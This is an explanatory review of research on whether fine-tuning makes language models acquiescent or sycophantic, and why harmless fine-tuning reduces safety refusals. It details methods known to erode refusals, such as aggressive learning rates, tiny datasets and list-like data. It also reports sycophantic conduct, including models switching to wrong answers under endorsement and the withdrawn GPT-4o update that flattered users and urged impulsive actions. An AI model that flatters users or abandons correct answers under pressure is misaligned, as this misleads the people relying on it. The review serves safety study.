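Preference training seems the stage of post-training most likely to produce acquiescence, because people may prefer answers that agree with them. An early test found little sign of this. In *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (2024), Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues compared three Llama 2 base models with the chat versions that Meta had trained on instructions and preferences. They rewrote survey questions with neutral options as leading questions. For example, a question about whether the United States was more united or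 more divided than before the coronavirus outbreak became "Wouldn't you agree that the United States is more united now?" There were 176 pairs of questions, and each model answered each version 50 times.

Leading questions were more likely to change the base models' answers than the chat versions', the opposite of what we would expect if preference training had made the models prone to agree. The chat versions were more sensitive to changes that hardly affect people, such as typing errors and scrambled letters. Where these changes affected both versions of a model significantly, the effect was on average 68% larger in the chat version. Tjuatja and colleagues saw no clear effect of instruction tuning alone, but they had only one model with which to test this, and its training data differed from that of the chat models.

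These models are old, and a leading question tests whether wording can increase agreement, not how much a model agrees when the wording is neutral. The result also doesn't extend to hints about the right answer. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that base models almost never follow such hints, although their tuned versions often do.

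### How much pretraining decides

Comparing a base model with its chat version shows that post-training changed the model, but not whether different training data would have changed it in the same way. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* by fine-tuning two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction dataset and on the other's. They ran each combination three times to allow for chance, and scored the resulting models on 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number.

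Models fine-tuned from the same base model had more similar patterns of bias than models fine-tuned on the same instruction data. The same held for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned on two common datasets. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining mainly shapes the biases and fine-tuning modifies them.

Fine-tuning can still have a large effect. On one test of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, the base models had almost no measurable bias, but the usual instruction tuning took T5 from −0.03 to 0.50 and OLMo from 0.04 to −0.32. Pretraining seems to matter largely by influencing which way tuning moves a model, which would be compatible with a lean towards "no" that appears only in the chat version of Llama. However, the 32 biases do not include a general preference for "yes" or "no", so applying the conclusion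 to acquiescence is an extrapolation.

*SoundnessBench* (2026), which tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from weak ones, gives a more direct example of a lean that was present before post-training. The base version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B marked down only 19.0% of the weak proposals, and the tuned version 19.2%. Both approved about 93% of the sound ones. Anyone who tested only the tuned model might have blamed its leniency on training to be agreeable. The prompt mattered far more than the tuning. Under a harsher prompt, the base model marked down 98.7% of the weak proposals but approved only 3.4% of the sound ones. The tuned model also became too strict, though less so.

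### Where recent models stand

Some of the 29 models in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* lean towards "yes" and others towards "no", as did the 56 chat models that Meyer and colleagues tested. Most of the 29 answered with step-by-step reasoning switched off. A typical question states that someone is probably going to a party and asks whether it is true that they might be there. Others ask whether it is *false*, which reverses the correct answer. The bias score is a model's accuracy when "yes" is correct minus its accuracy when "no" is correct, so it runs from +1 for a model that always says "yes" to −1 for one that always says "no".

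Fifteen of the models leaned towards "yes" and fourteen towards "no". The scores ranged from +0.84 for the smallest Qwen 3 model to −0.66 for the smallest Gemma 4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +0.10, Claude Opus 4.7 −0.25 and GPT-5.4-mini −0.34. Small models had most of the extreme scores, as we would expect if the bias matters most on hard questions.

Models from the same developer sometimes leaned in different directions. All four Gemma 4 models favoured "no", but the six Qwen 3 models, from smallest to largest, scored +0.84, +0.53, −0.57, +0.28, −0.39 and −0.17. If Qwen's post-training had a consistent effect on yes-saying, something else about the individual models must have outweighed it. The benchmark did not include their base versions, so we can't tell how far post-training shifted each one.

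It seems unlikely, then, that post-training as a whole makes models say "yes" more. But the general acquiescence hypothesis is about later fine-tuning on harmless data, and post-training combines several kinds of training that could have opposite effects. Learning to follow harmless instructions might make a model say "yes" more while learning to refuse makes it say "no" more, and the balance could differ between developers. Later fine-tuning on harmless instructions would then have only the first effect. Comparing a base model with a finished chat model cannot rule this out, because it measures only the combined effect.

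## Why do models refuse less after ordinary fine-tuning?

Researchers have studied how harmless fine-tuning affects refusals much more closely than how it affects agreement with statements. A drop in refusals is consistent with all four hypotheses, so the useful evidence is about which refusals disappear, what changes inside the model, and which kinds of training reduce refusals the most.

### The first measurements

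In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2 on public datasets. Two of these, Alpaca and Dolly, contain everyday instructions with helpful answers, and a third, LLaVA-Instruct, contains questions about images. They then sent the models 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that Meta's or OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each reply for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of replies that scored 5.

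| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ slightly because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Mixing 250 safety examples into Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's final rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, but mixing in 1,000 did not lower it further.

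In both models and with every dataset, fine-tuning reduced refusals of requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning more than refusals in other categories. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety training or the pretraining text may have covered some categories better than others.

This seems to count against explanations in which fine-tuning makes a model comply regardless of content, but it rules out only the simplest version. If a model complied automatically with a fixed share of requests and judged the rest as before, it would lose about the same share of its refusals in every category. A higher threshold for refusing would produce unequal losses. Suppose a model refuses 99.9% of requests to help with terrorism and 97.7% of requests for campaign messages. If its threshold rises by one standard deviation, these rates fall to 98.2% and 84.1%. The second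 rate falls further because more of the campaign requests were close to the threshold.

People also acquiesce unevenly, doing so more on difficult questions. A bias towards agreeing that is the same for all requests can therefore affect some categories more than others, as long as it adds to the model's judgement instead of replacing it. We could test this by checking whether the model's threshold for refusing moved equally far in each category. But 30 requests per category are too few when the model refuses nearly all of them before fine-tuning, and the test would also need harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones in each category.

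### How much the results vary by chance

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested how repeatable such measurements are. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on Dolly and on Alpaca, repeating each run five times with a different random seed, which determines chance details of training such as the order of the examples. They then measured how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. After four passes through Dolly, Llama fulfilled 73% with one seed and 82% with another.

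That gap of 9 points is larger than any difference between datasets for the same model in the table above, so we can't tell from the table whether Alpaca increases harmfulness more than Dolly does. We can be more confident in the increases themselves, because fine-tuning on these datasets made both models substantially more harmful with every seed.

The high compliance rates may partly reflect the choice of models. Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned, but their links lead to the base versions, which have had little training in refusal. Some of the responses counted as compliance were also harmless. When a user asked for insults to use on a relative with different politics, a fine-tuned Llama replied with a mild prediction about the economy, and the automatic evaluator counted the request as fulfilled. This resembles misresponse in a survey, because the model seems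 to have failed to track what the user wanted.

### Near-total losses after 100 examples

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found much larger losses in newer models. They used three versions each of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B: the developer's chat version and two versions to which they had added safety training, one with 256 examples and the other with about 10,000. They fine-tuned each version on 100 Alpaca examples, then sent it the 330 harmful requests that Qi and colleagues used in 2023.

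Guo and colleagues fine-tuned all the model's parameters in some runs. In others, they used LoRA, a method that takes less compute because it keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small number of added ones. The table gives the harmful compliance rates.

| Model | Added safety examples | Before | After, all parameters | After, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% |
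| Llama 3.1 8B | 256 | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | none | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 256 | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10,000 | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% |

Fine-tuning on Dolly reduced refusals by a similar amount, with final compliance rates between 65% and 80% when all parameters could change. Models that had learned to refuse from preferences kept their refusals no better than models that had learned from example refusals. Compliance in a version of Llama trained on preferences rose from 0% to 67%.

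However, the size of the loss depended on the test. On StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, a model with 10,000 added safety examples refused 90% before fine-tuning and 47% afterwards. The original chat version had refused 45%, so on this test fine-tuning removed nearly all of the gain from the added safety training.

### The refusal signal survives inside the model

To find out what had changed, Guo and colleagues used the *logit lens*. A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, and the output of the last layer determines the next word. The logit lens treats the output of an earlier layer as if it were final and shows which next words it would make most likely. They applied it just before the model starts its reply to a harmful request, and compared the likelihood of words that begin refusals with that of words that begin compliant answers.

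In the safety-trained model, support for refusing grew through the later layers until it overtook support for complying. After fine-tuning, support for refusing still grew, but support for complying rose earlier and ended up higher.

They then used *activation patching* to copy internal states between the two models. Replacing the fine-tuned model's final-layer state with the safety-trained model's state for the same request restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal words. The opposite swap made the safety-trained model favour compliance.

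The 96.9% figure is weak evidence of where in the network the change occurred. The final-layer state determines the next word almost by itself, so copying it amounts to copying the other model's choice of word, and the swap would have worked wherever the change was. The swaps at earlier layers are more informative. They had less effect, which suggests that much of the change from refusal to answer happens in the fine-tuned model's later layers.

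Guo and colleagues also measured how sensitive refusals are to small changes in the parameters. After fine-tuning, this sensitivity rose about elevenfold in part of the last layer, compared with only a fifth for science questions. They take this as a sign that the route from recognising a harmful request to refusing it is fragile. But they calculate sensitivity from how strongly the parameters would have to change to make a refusal more likely, which is bound to be small in a model that already refuses and larger in one that has stopped. The loss of refusals may therefore have caused the rise in sensitivity, rather than the other way round.

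A few safety examples were enough to restore refusals. Ten brought harmful compliance back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Making each reply begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" also lowered harmful compliance without further training, from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama with 256 added safety examples and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the one with 10,000. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model keeps the information it needs to refuse and that fine-tuning changes how the later layers use it. Using a different kind of analysis, *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* also concludes that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour within a model rather than erasing it.

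### A moved threshold or lost recognition?

These findings fit a threshold shift better than a loss of harm recognition. A model that no longer recognised harm would have no obvious reason to favour refusal words when given a harmful request. Ten examples also seem too few to teach it the difference between harmful and harmless requests from scratch, whereas moving a threshold back could take much less training.

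The case is incomplete because Guo and colleagues used the logit lens only on harmful requests. If support for refusing grows just as much on harmless ones, its growth doesn't show that the model detects harm. They also tested the restored models on exam questions but not on harmless requests that look harmful. Ten safety examples might have taught the models to refuse anything that looks harmful, which would also produce a harmful compliance rate of 0%.

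The effect of "I'm sorry" is particularly weak evidence, because the phrase also works on models that have never learned to refuse. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested similar phrases at the start of replies from the base version of Llama 2. The share of harmful answers fell from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. A reply that begins with an apology usually continues as a refusal, both in ordinary text and in a chat model's training data.

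*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) offers some independent support for the view that a model can recognise harm without refusing. It found that chat models' internal signs of recognising harm become clearer as they write a harmful answer, even though they keep writing it. But these models had not undergone harmless fine-tuning, so the result does not explain why models refuse less after it.

None of this is evidence of a general acquiescence bias. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, the signal that overtakes refusal is support for words that begin an answer to a request. They did not test whether the same models accepted more false statements or agreed with more opinions. One of their tests of general ability, BoolQ, does consist of yes/no questions, and the accuracy of Llama's original chat version on it fell from 84% to 75% after fine-tuning on 100 examples. If the model had acquired a general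 acquiescence bias, most of its new mistakes should be wrong "yes" answers, but Guo and colleagues report only the accuracy.

### The first few words of an answer

Qi and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training is *shallow*, meaning that it mainly changes the first few words of a reply. When they sent harmful requests to Llama 2, 96% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They also found that chat models' predictions on harmful answers differed from the base models' by far the most at the first few words. If a suitable opening is enough to produce a refusal, a model can satisfy safety training without changing much else. Fine-tuning on answers that go straight to the point could then undo safety training just by making apologetic openings less likely.

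To test whether fine-tuning reduces refusals by changing how replies begin, researchers fine-tuned models with a penalty for changing the first five tokens (words or pieces of words) of a reply. Ordinary fine-tuning on summaries of conversations raised Llama 2's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 1.5% to 23.4%. With the penalty, the rate rose to only 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good. On a dataset of database queries, the rate after fine-tuning was 15.4% without the penalty and 3.2% with it.

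This is good evidence that the losses depend on the opening words, but shallow safety training does not always lead to large losses. Google's Gemma used a stock opening for its refusals just as reliably as Llama 2, yet the same fine-tuning on the three harmless datasets raised its harmful compliance rate from 1.8% to at most 2.9%. Safety training also need not be shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged form of safety training that, between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer, discouraged unsafe words 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did.

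If fine-tuning mainly changes how replies begin, we have no particular reason to expect models to agree with false statements more often, unless the training answers often begin with "yes".

### Aggressive training

In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) attribute the loss of refusals more to poor training settings than to the data. The *learning rate* controls how far each training step moves the parameters, and the *batch size* is the number of examples each step averages over. High learning rates and small batches produce large, erratic changes to the parameters. After Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on Dolly with their standard settings, 16.0% of its replies to a set of harmful requests contained no refusal phrase. Gentler settings reduced this to 4.6%, and the model followed ordinary instructions slightly better. The difference was larger in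 two smaller models, Qwen 2.5 3B (63.5% against 13.3%) and Phi-3 (49.0% against 18.3%).

Randomly changing Llama 2's parameters also reduced its refusals sooner than its general ability, even though random changes don't teach a model to be helpful or agreeable. Fine-tuning may work differently, but this result shows that a model can refuse less without learning to comply from its training examples.

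Kim and colleagues' results also provide a rare check on whether fine-tuning moves the threshold or weakens discrimination. They tested the fine-tuned models on elaborately disguised harmful requests and on harmless requests written in a similar style. Besides the standard and gentler settings, they tried keeping a running average of the parameters, starting from the original model, to limit how far the fine-tuned model could move from the original. The table gives d′ and c, calculated from their figures on the assumption that every reply they did not count as compliance was a refusal.

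| Model | Training | Refused, harmful | Refused, harmless | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | standard | 42.5% | 19.5% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 7B | gentler | 51.2% | 25.2% | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Llama 2 7B | averaged | 62.8% | 20.0% | 1.17 | 0.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | standard | 16.9% | 11.4% | 0.25 | 1.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | gentler | 33.3% | 20.0% | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | averaged | 29.5% | 12.4% | 0.62 | 0.85 |
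| Phi-3 | standard | 20.1% | 17.1% | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Phi-3 | gentler | 34.4% | 22.4% | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Phi-3 | averaged | 50.7% | 21.4% | 0.81 | 0.39 |

In Llama 2, the standard and gentler settings differ almost entirely in the threshold for refusing. But in all three models, the averaged version best separates harmful from harmless requests, refusing many more of the harmful ones than the standard version does and only slightly more of the harmless ones. If the averaged versions are the closest to the original models, standard fine-tuning probably made the models worse at telling the two apart as well as readier to comply.

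This is evidence against a pure threshold shift, but it doesn't show that the models recognise harm less well, because automatic compliance with some requests would also lower the calculated d′. A small loss of skill might matter more with disguised requests, which are harder to recognise as harmful than the plain ones Guo and colleagues used. We can't measure how far the threshold and d′ each moved, because Kim and colleagues do not give the original models' rates on this test.

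The standard versions also scored worst on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with common misconceptions. Llama 2 scored 33% with standard fine-tuning and 49% with averaging, and Qwen scored 32% and 66%. Fine-tuning may have made the models more likely to accept falsehoods, as the general acquiescence hypothesis predicts, or it may have made them lose knowledge. Either would lower the overall scores, so those scores can't distinguish between the two explanations.

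### Training data that resembles harmful answers

Fine-tuning on some harmless datasets doesn't measurably reduce refusals. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on ORCA, another collection of instructions with helpful answers. The model's harmful compliance rate was 0% after training on 15,000 examples and 0.2% after 50,000. If training on helpful answers always pushed a model towards saying yes, ORCA should have had an effect too.

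*What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) attributes much of the drop in refusals to harmless training examples that resemble harmful ones. After fine-tuning on 100 such examples from the Alpaca dataset, Llama 2 complied with 71% of harmful requests. With 100 random examples, the average was 13%, though results varied widely between runs. Many of the damaging examples were lists or mathematics problems. Instructions for committing a crime are often written as a list of steps, so the model may be learning an answer format that suits harmful requests as well as harmless ones.

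Fine-tuning data need not resemble harmful examples to make a model refuse less, though resemblance makes the effect worse. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on examples that He and colleagues' method ranks as least risky, and its harmful compliance rate still exceeded 52% in all three versions. With random examples, the rate was between 63% and 83%.

Training on lists does not always make a model refuse less. In *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the format of the training answers affects how many refusals a model loses, and in their experiments clearly itemised answers usually helped to preserve refusals.

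Models may keep more of their tendency to refuse when the training answers resemble those they would have given themselves, which would reconcile these findings. Li and colleagues had a chat model put the answers into the itemised format, which may have brought them closer to chat models' usual style. Fraser and colleagues tested the idea more directly by fine-tuning Llama on its own answers to the questions in Dolly and Alpaca. The resulting model was much less harmful than one trained on the original answers. Familiar answers require smaller changes to the parameters, and Kim and colleagues found that models whose parameters had changed more tended to comply with more harmful requests. The resemblance between training data and harmful requests may therefore matter less than how much the data changes the model.

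Wang and colleagues argue instead that the drop in refusals depends on whether training replaces a refusal with an answer, even when the request is harmless. This explanation is closer to acquiescence than the others because the model learns to comply with requests it would have declined, but it still doesn't involve learning to agree with false statements.

A particular kind of training could still make a model agree indiscriminately, even though the effect of fine-tuning depends on the data. Because of that dependence, finding no increase in agreement after training on one dataset does not show that fine-tuning never causes one.

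### Why reported losses range from slight to near total

Much of the range comes from how strongly training changes the model. In 2023, Qi and colleagues used the settings Meta recommended for Llama 2. Guo and colleagues used a higher learning rate and much smaller batches, which help explain why 100 examples did more damage in their experiments than all of Alpaca did in Qi's.

LoRA often limits the loss of refusals, as Guo and colleagues' results show, but it protects less as the training data grows. With LoRA, the original chat version of Llama 3.1 reached a harmful compliance rate of 45% after 5,000 examples. *HyperSafe* (2026) also reports that fine-tuning with LoRA raised average harmful rates from 1–5% to 19–31%.

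The original safety training also matters. Gemma kept its refusals where Llama 2 lost many, and Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning on one dataset nearly tripled a Mistral model's rate of harmful answers but slightly lowered Llama 3's. However, more safety training does not always protect a model better. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, adding 256 safety examples made Llama 3.1 more compliant than adding none, although adding 10,000 made it less compliant.

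There is little evidence on the effect of size, because most of these models have between 1 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current models. Developers who let customers fine-tune those larger models can also add safeguards. Fraser and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini became less harmful after fine-tuning through OpenAI's service, but we cannot tell from this result what fine-tuning alone would have done. The service's log recorded a check against OpenAI's usage policies, and the researchers suspect that OpenAI had added further protections.

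Harsh training also makes it harder to tell why a model has changed. Llama 3.1's original chat version scored 69% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Its score fell to 55% after training on 100 examples and to 28% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. If a model in that state answers "yes" to a false statement, it may have become more likely to agree or less able to recognise that the statement is false.

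## Is siding with the user the same as acquiescence?

Suppose a user writes that tea is better than coffee and asks whether the model agrees. If the model says yes, it may have a stable preference for tea, accept any statement put to it (acquiescence), or side with the user (sycophancy). A test with one opinion per topic can't distinguish these tendencies. Stating the opposite opinion as well exposes a stable preference, but separating acquiescence from sycophancy also requires changing who holds the opinion. The table shows how a model with only one of these tendencies would answer.

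| User's view | Question | Prefers tea | Acquiescent | Sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea is better | Is tea better? | yes | yes | yes |
| Coffee is better | Is coffee better? | no | yes | yes |
| Coffee is better | Is tea better? | yes | yes | no |
| None given | Is coffee better? | no | yes | no consistent answer |

### Both sides of 25 topics

In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) applied the logic of balanced keying to users' opinions by testing whether a model agreed with each of two opposite views on 25 topics. In each prompt, Buchan told Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, that it was a friend having a casual conversation and should give its "genuine opinion, not a balanced analysis". Buchan then stated a view beginning with "I think" and asked whether the model agreed. Buchan tested each view 20 times.

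On seven topics, the model agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time. Five were matters of taste, such as cats versus dogs and tea versus coffee. The other two were whether classical music is superior to pop and whether sugar is as addictive as hard drugs. Buchan reports average agreement of 93% on these topics, but the published figures for individual topics average about 90%.

Testing both sides also suggested that one apparent case of sycophancy was a preference for books. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies, but only 16% of the time that movies are better than books.

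The next table groups all 25 topics, using averages calculated from Buchan's figures. The bias is the sum of the two agreement rates minus 1, the same measure Huang used for moral dilemmas. For the misconceptions and the established facts, the first statement is the one Buchan treats as false.

| Topics | First statement | Opposite statement | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matters of taste (6) | 95% | 78% | +0.73 |
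| Debatable opinions, such as remote work (7) | 78% | 39% | +0.17 |
| Common misconceptions (6) | 28% | 48% | −0.24 |
| Established facts (6) | 1% | 89% | −0.10 |

A model that agreed with everything would have a bias of +1 in every row. This model leaned heavily towards agreement on taste and slightly towards disagreement on facts. It accepted each false statement in the last row, such as that the Earth is flat or that vaccines cause autism, at most 6% of the time, even though the user had just claimed to believe it. Because users claimed to believe every statement in the table, the results do not show whether the model was acquiescing or siding with the user.

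### What happened without the friendly prompt

Buchan repeated the test on three of the sycophantic topics with two other prompts, asking about each view ten times. Agreement fell from 93% to 5% when Buchan gave only the statement and asked whether the model agreed, and to 2% when the model was told that it was an expert giving an honest assessment of something "a user claims".

The 5% figure is evidence against acquiescence, since an acquiescent model should accept a statement whether or not anybody claims to believe it. But the 2% figure doesn't fit simple sycophancy either, because the expert prompt still attributed the view to a user. Both new prompts left out the casual prompt's friend role and its request for an opinion rather than a balanced analysis. Without these, the model may have declined to rank cats against dogs, which would make rejecting both statements consistent. Buchan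 concludes that the casual prompt created a social setting in which the model put agreement first.

A researcher could isolate the effect of the user by keeping the friendly role and attributing the opinion to a stranger, or by having the user hold the opposite view. Three topics and one small model are also a narrow basis for a general conclusion. Buchan did find that Mistral 7B agreed with both sides of mostly the same topics under the casual prompt.

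### Turning agreement down inside the model

Buchan also tried to reduce sycophancy by *steering*, which means adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it writes. To get the pattern, Buchan took the model's average activity just before replies that disagreed with the user and subtracted its average just before replies that agreed. Adding this pattern should make the model disagree more.

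It cut agreement on the sycophantic topics by 89%, which would count as a success on an ordinary test of sycophancy. But it also cut agreement with true statements by 14%, making the model less likely to affirm that the Earth is round. The 14% figure appears to leave out a statement about dinosaurs that the model had agreed with only 55% of the time. Across all six true statements, agreement fell by 20%.

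The pattern therefore affects agreement in general, though it affects some kinds more than others. It had an effect even when no user had endorsed the statement. With the plain prompt and half the steering strength, agreement with three true statements fell from 100% to 70%. This is some evidence that agreeing with a user and accepting an unattributed statement share part of their mechanism. However, agreeing always meant answering "yes", so the shared part could be only a preference for that word.

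Buchan next compared the model's activity when it agreed on sycophantic topics and when it agreed with established facts. The main patterns of variation in the two sets overlapped by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.32 when Buchan divided the same replies at random. Buchan concludes that the model represents the two kinds of agreement differently, but that the steering pattern overlaps equally with both and so cannot target just one.

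In this comparison, one set of replies was mostly about pets, drinks and seasons, and the other was about the shape of the Earth and vaccines. A random division mixes these subjects, so the lower overlap might reflect what the replies were about rather than why the model agreed. Comparing agreement with true and false claims on the same subjects would be more convincing.

### Early evidence that training encourages sycophancy

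Researchers have suspected for years that post-training makes models side with users. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) traces the idea to Perez and colleagues (2022), who reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of preference training, can amplify sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues (2023) found a likely reason. According to *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026), they found that matching the user's stated views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Training a model to satisfy these preferences could increase several forms of sycophancy.

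Wei and colleagues (2023) studied Flan-PaLM, a family of instruction-tuned Google models. Models of every size changed answers they otherwise almost always got right when the prompt combined a claim of authority with a statement of the user's belief. Because all of these models were tuned, the result does not isolate the effect of tuning.

### Whose word does the model take?

Pan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs*, measured deference to the user when the content gives no reason to prefer either speaker. In their test conversations, the user and the assistant assign different values to the same thing. For example, the user might say that a variable is 12 and the assistant that it is 47. A final question asks for the value. Each speaker speaks last equally often, so a model that always repeats the latest value shows no bias. The score runs from +1 for always taking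 the user's value to −1 for always taking the assistant's.

This test separates sycophancy from acquiescence better than asking "Do you agree?" does, because both values have been asserted and accepting one means rejecting the other. A general tendency to accept assertions would not explain why a model prefers the user's value.

Among 26 open-weight models, the base models were close to neutral, the instruction-tuned ones strongly favoured the user, and those trained to reason step by step favoured the user only weakly. Among 26 commercial models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 scored close to +0.8, but the newer Claude 4 and GPT-5 models scored low or showed no obvious bias.

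We can't learn much from the neutrality of base models, since they have not yet learned to treat "user" and "assistant" as different parties. A neutral score also doesn't mean that a reasoning model judges claims on their merits. Pan and colleagues read some of the reasoning and found that the models mostly just looked for the most recent value.

Their training experiments are better evidence about causes. They fine-tuned the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on several public datasets. Both models favoured the user more after training on either of two collections of human or AI preferences, and less after training on worked solutions to mathematics and science problems. If the general acquiescence hypothesis covers every kind of harmless fine-tuning, the results for worked solutions contradict it, at least for this form of agreement.

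Pan and colleagues also trained the bias into models directly, by rewarding either the user's values or the assistant's for a few hundred steps. The models shifted towards whichever speaker's values were rewarded. Training on numbers carried over to questions about the colours of objects, and training on either numbers or colours carried over to debates about philosophy and policy. Scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions hardly changed. So fine-tuning can instil a bias that spreads well beyond its training data, but this bias is towards a particular speaker rather than towards agreement in general.

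### Knowing the answer and resisting pressure

De Marez and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about post-training. They tested 56 open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters on factual questions with one right and one wrong option. For each model, they used only questions it could answer correctly without pressure, then added an endorsement of the wrong option and recorded whether the model switched to it.

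The method separates two reasons for switching. The *truth margin* is the model's preference for the right answer before any pressure, measured as the log probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one. The *push* is how far the pressure shifts that preference. A push of 3 towards the wrong answer makes a model with a margin of 2 switch, but not a model with a margin of 5. Counting switches alone would make the first model look more deferential, when the push was the same for both and the first model only started with a weaker preference for the right answer.

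Across 23 pairs of base and tuned models, tuning lowered the rate of switching from 23.3% to 16.3% on the same questions. Almost all of this reduction came from larger truth margins. Relative to the spread of each model's margins, the tuned models were not detectably harder or easier to push. The benefit also depended on model size. Under the most effective form of pressure for each model, tuning reduced switching in 17 of the 23 pairs, and five of the six exceptions were models with at most 4 billion parameters.

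Differences between the tasks probably explain why tuned models favour the user in one study but resist users better than base models in another. A model has learned nothing in training about an invented variable, so even a slight tendency to favour the user can decide the answer. On factual questions, that tendency has to outweigh what the model has learned. Buchan's topics fit the same pattern, since the model agreed with both sides on matters of taste but not on matters of fact.

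Truth margins may also explain why steering had such unequal effects. Buchan argues that the starting points were comparable because the model agreed almost equally often with sycophantic and true statements before steering. But a model that agrees 95% of the time might be close to disagreeing or very far from it. If the model was closer to disagreeing about tea than about the Earth, equally strong steering could reverse its agreement about tea and leave most of its agreement about the Earth intact.

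This matters for any test of benign fine-tuning. A model that has lost general knowledge in training would favour true answers over false ones by a smaller margin, so it would probably give in to users more often even if it had become no more deferential.

### Does it matter who endorses the claim?

In De Marez and colleagues' tests, models deferred to a random person about as often as to a confident user. They switched to the wrong answer 47% of the time when a user was very sure of it and 46% of the time when the prompt cited a random person's testimony. They switched 55% of the time when an expert endorsed the wrong answer and 33% of the time when the prompt promised a reward for it. When the prompt said who the user was, such as a child or a professor, but endorsed no answer, models changed their answer less than 1% of the time.

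Some of this switching may be reasonable. *BASIL* (2025) points out that a prompt meant to induce sycophancy can contain real evidence, so a changed answer may be a rational update. An expert's opinion is evidence, and so to a lesser degree is a stranger's, but a bribe isn't, which makes the 33% harder to defend. Either way, a model that gives equal weight to users and strangers is responding to endorsements in general rather than siding with the user. That is closer to acquiescence, but it still depends on somebody endorsing the claim.

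In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that carry such endorsements. They studied multiple-choice science questions that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered correctly on its own but got wrong after a user proposed a wrong answer. They focused on *attention heads*, components that move information from one place in the text to another.

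A small group of attention heads in the earlier layers carries the user's opinion. When Chen and colleagues replaced the output of four of these heads with what the same heads produced in a run without the opinion, the model adopted the user's wrong answer in 13.5% of cases, down from 100%. A separate group in later layers retrieves whichever answer the model gives.

They then compared the chat model with its base version. Because "I" and "you" have no fixed referents for a base model, they replaced the user's voice with a bare assertion, such as "The answer is (B)." Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads were the same in both versions. But the chat model's ten strongest had more than twice the effect that the same heads had in the base model, while the heads that retrieve answers had barely changed.

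This is the most direct evidence here from model internals that post-training can make a model more receptive to assertions regardless of who makes them. It doesn't establish acquiescence, because the assertion was part of the user's message to the chat model, which may have processed it as the user's view. The comparison also used only one pair of models and only questions on which both could be misled. Applying Chen and colleagues' method to assertions in a quoted document that the user disagrees with could help separate acquiescence from siding with the user.

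### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 shows that new post-training can make a widely used model more sycophantic. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. The company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* called the update "overly flattering or agreeable". Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

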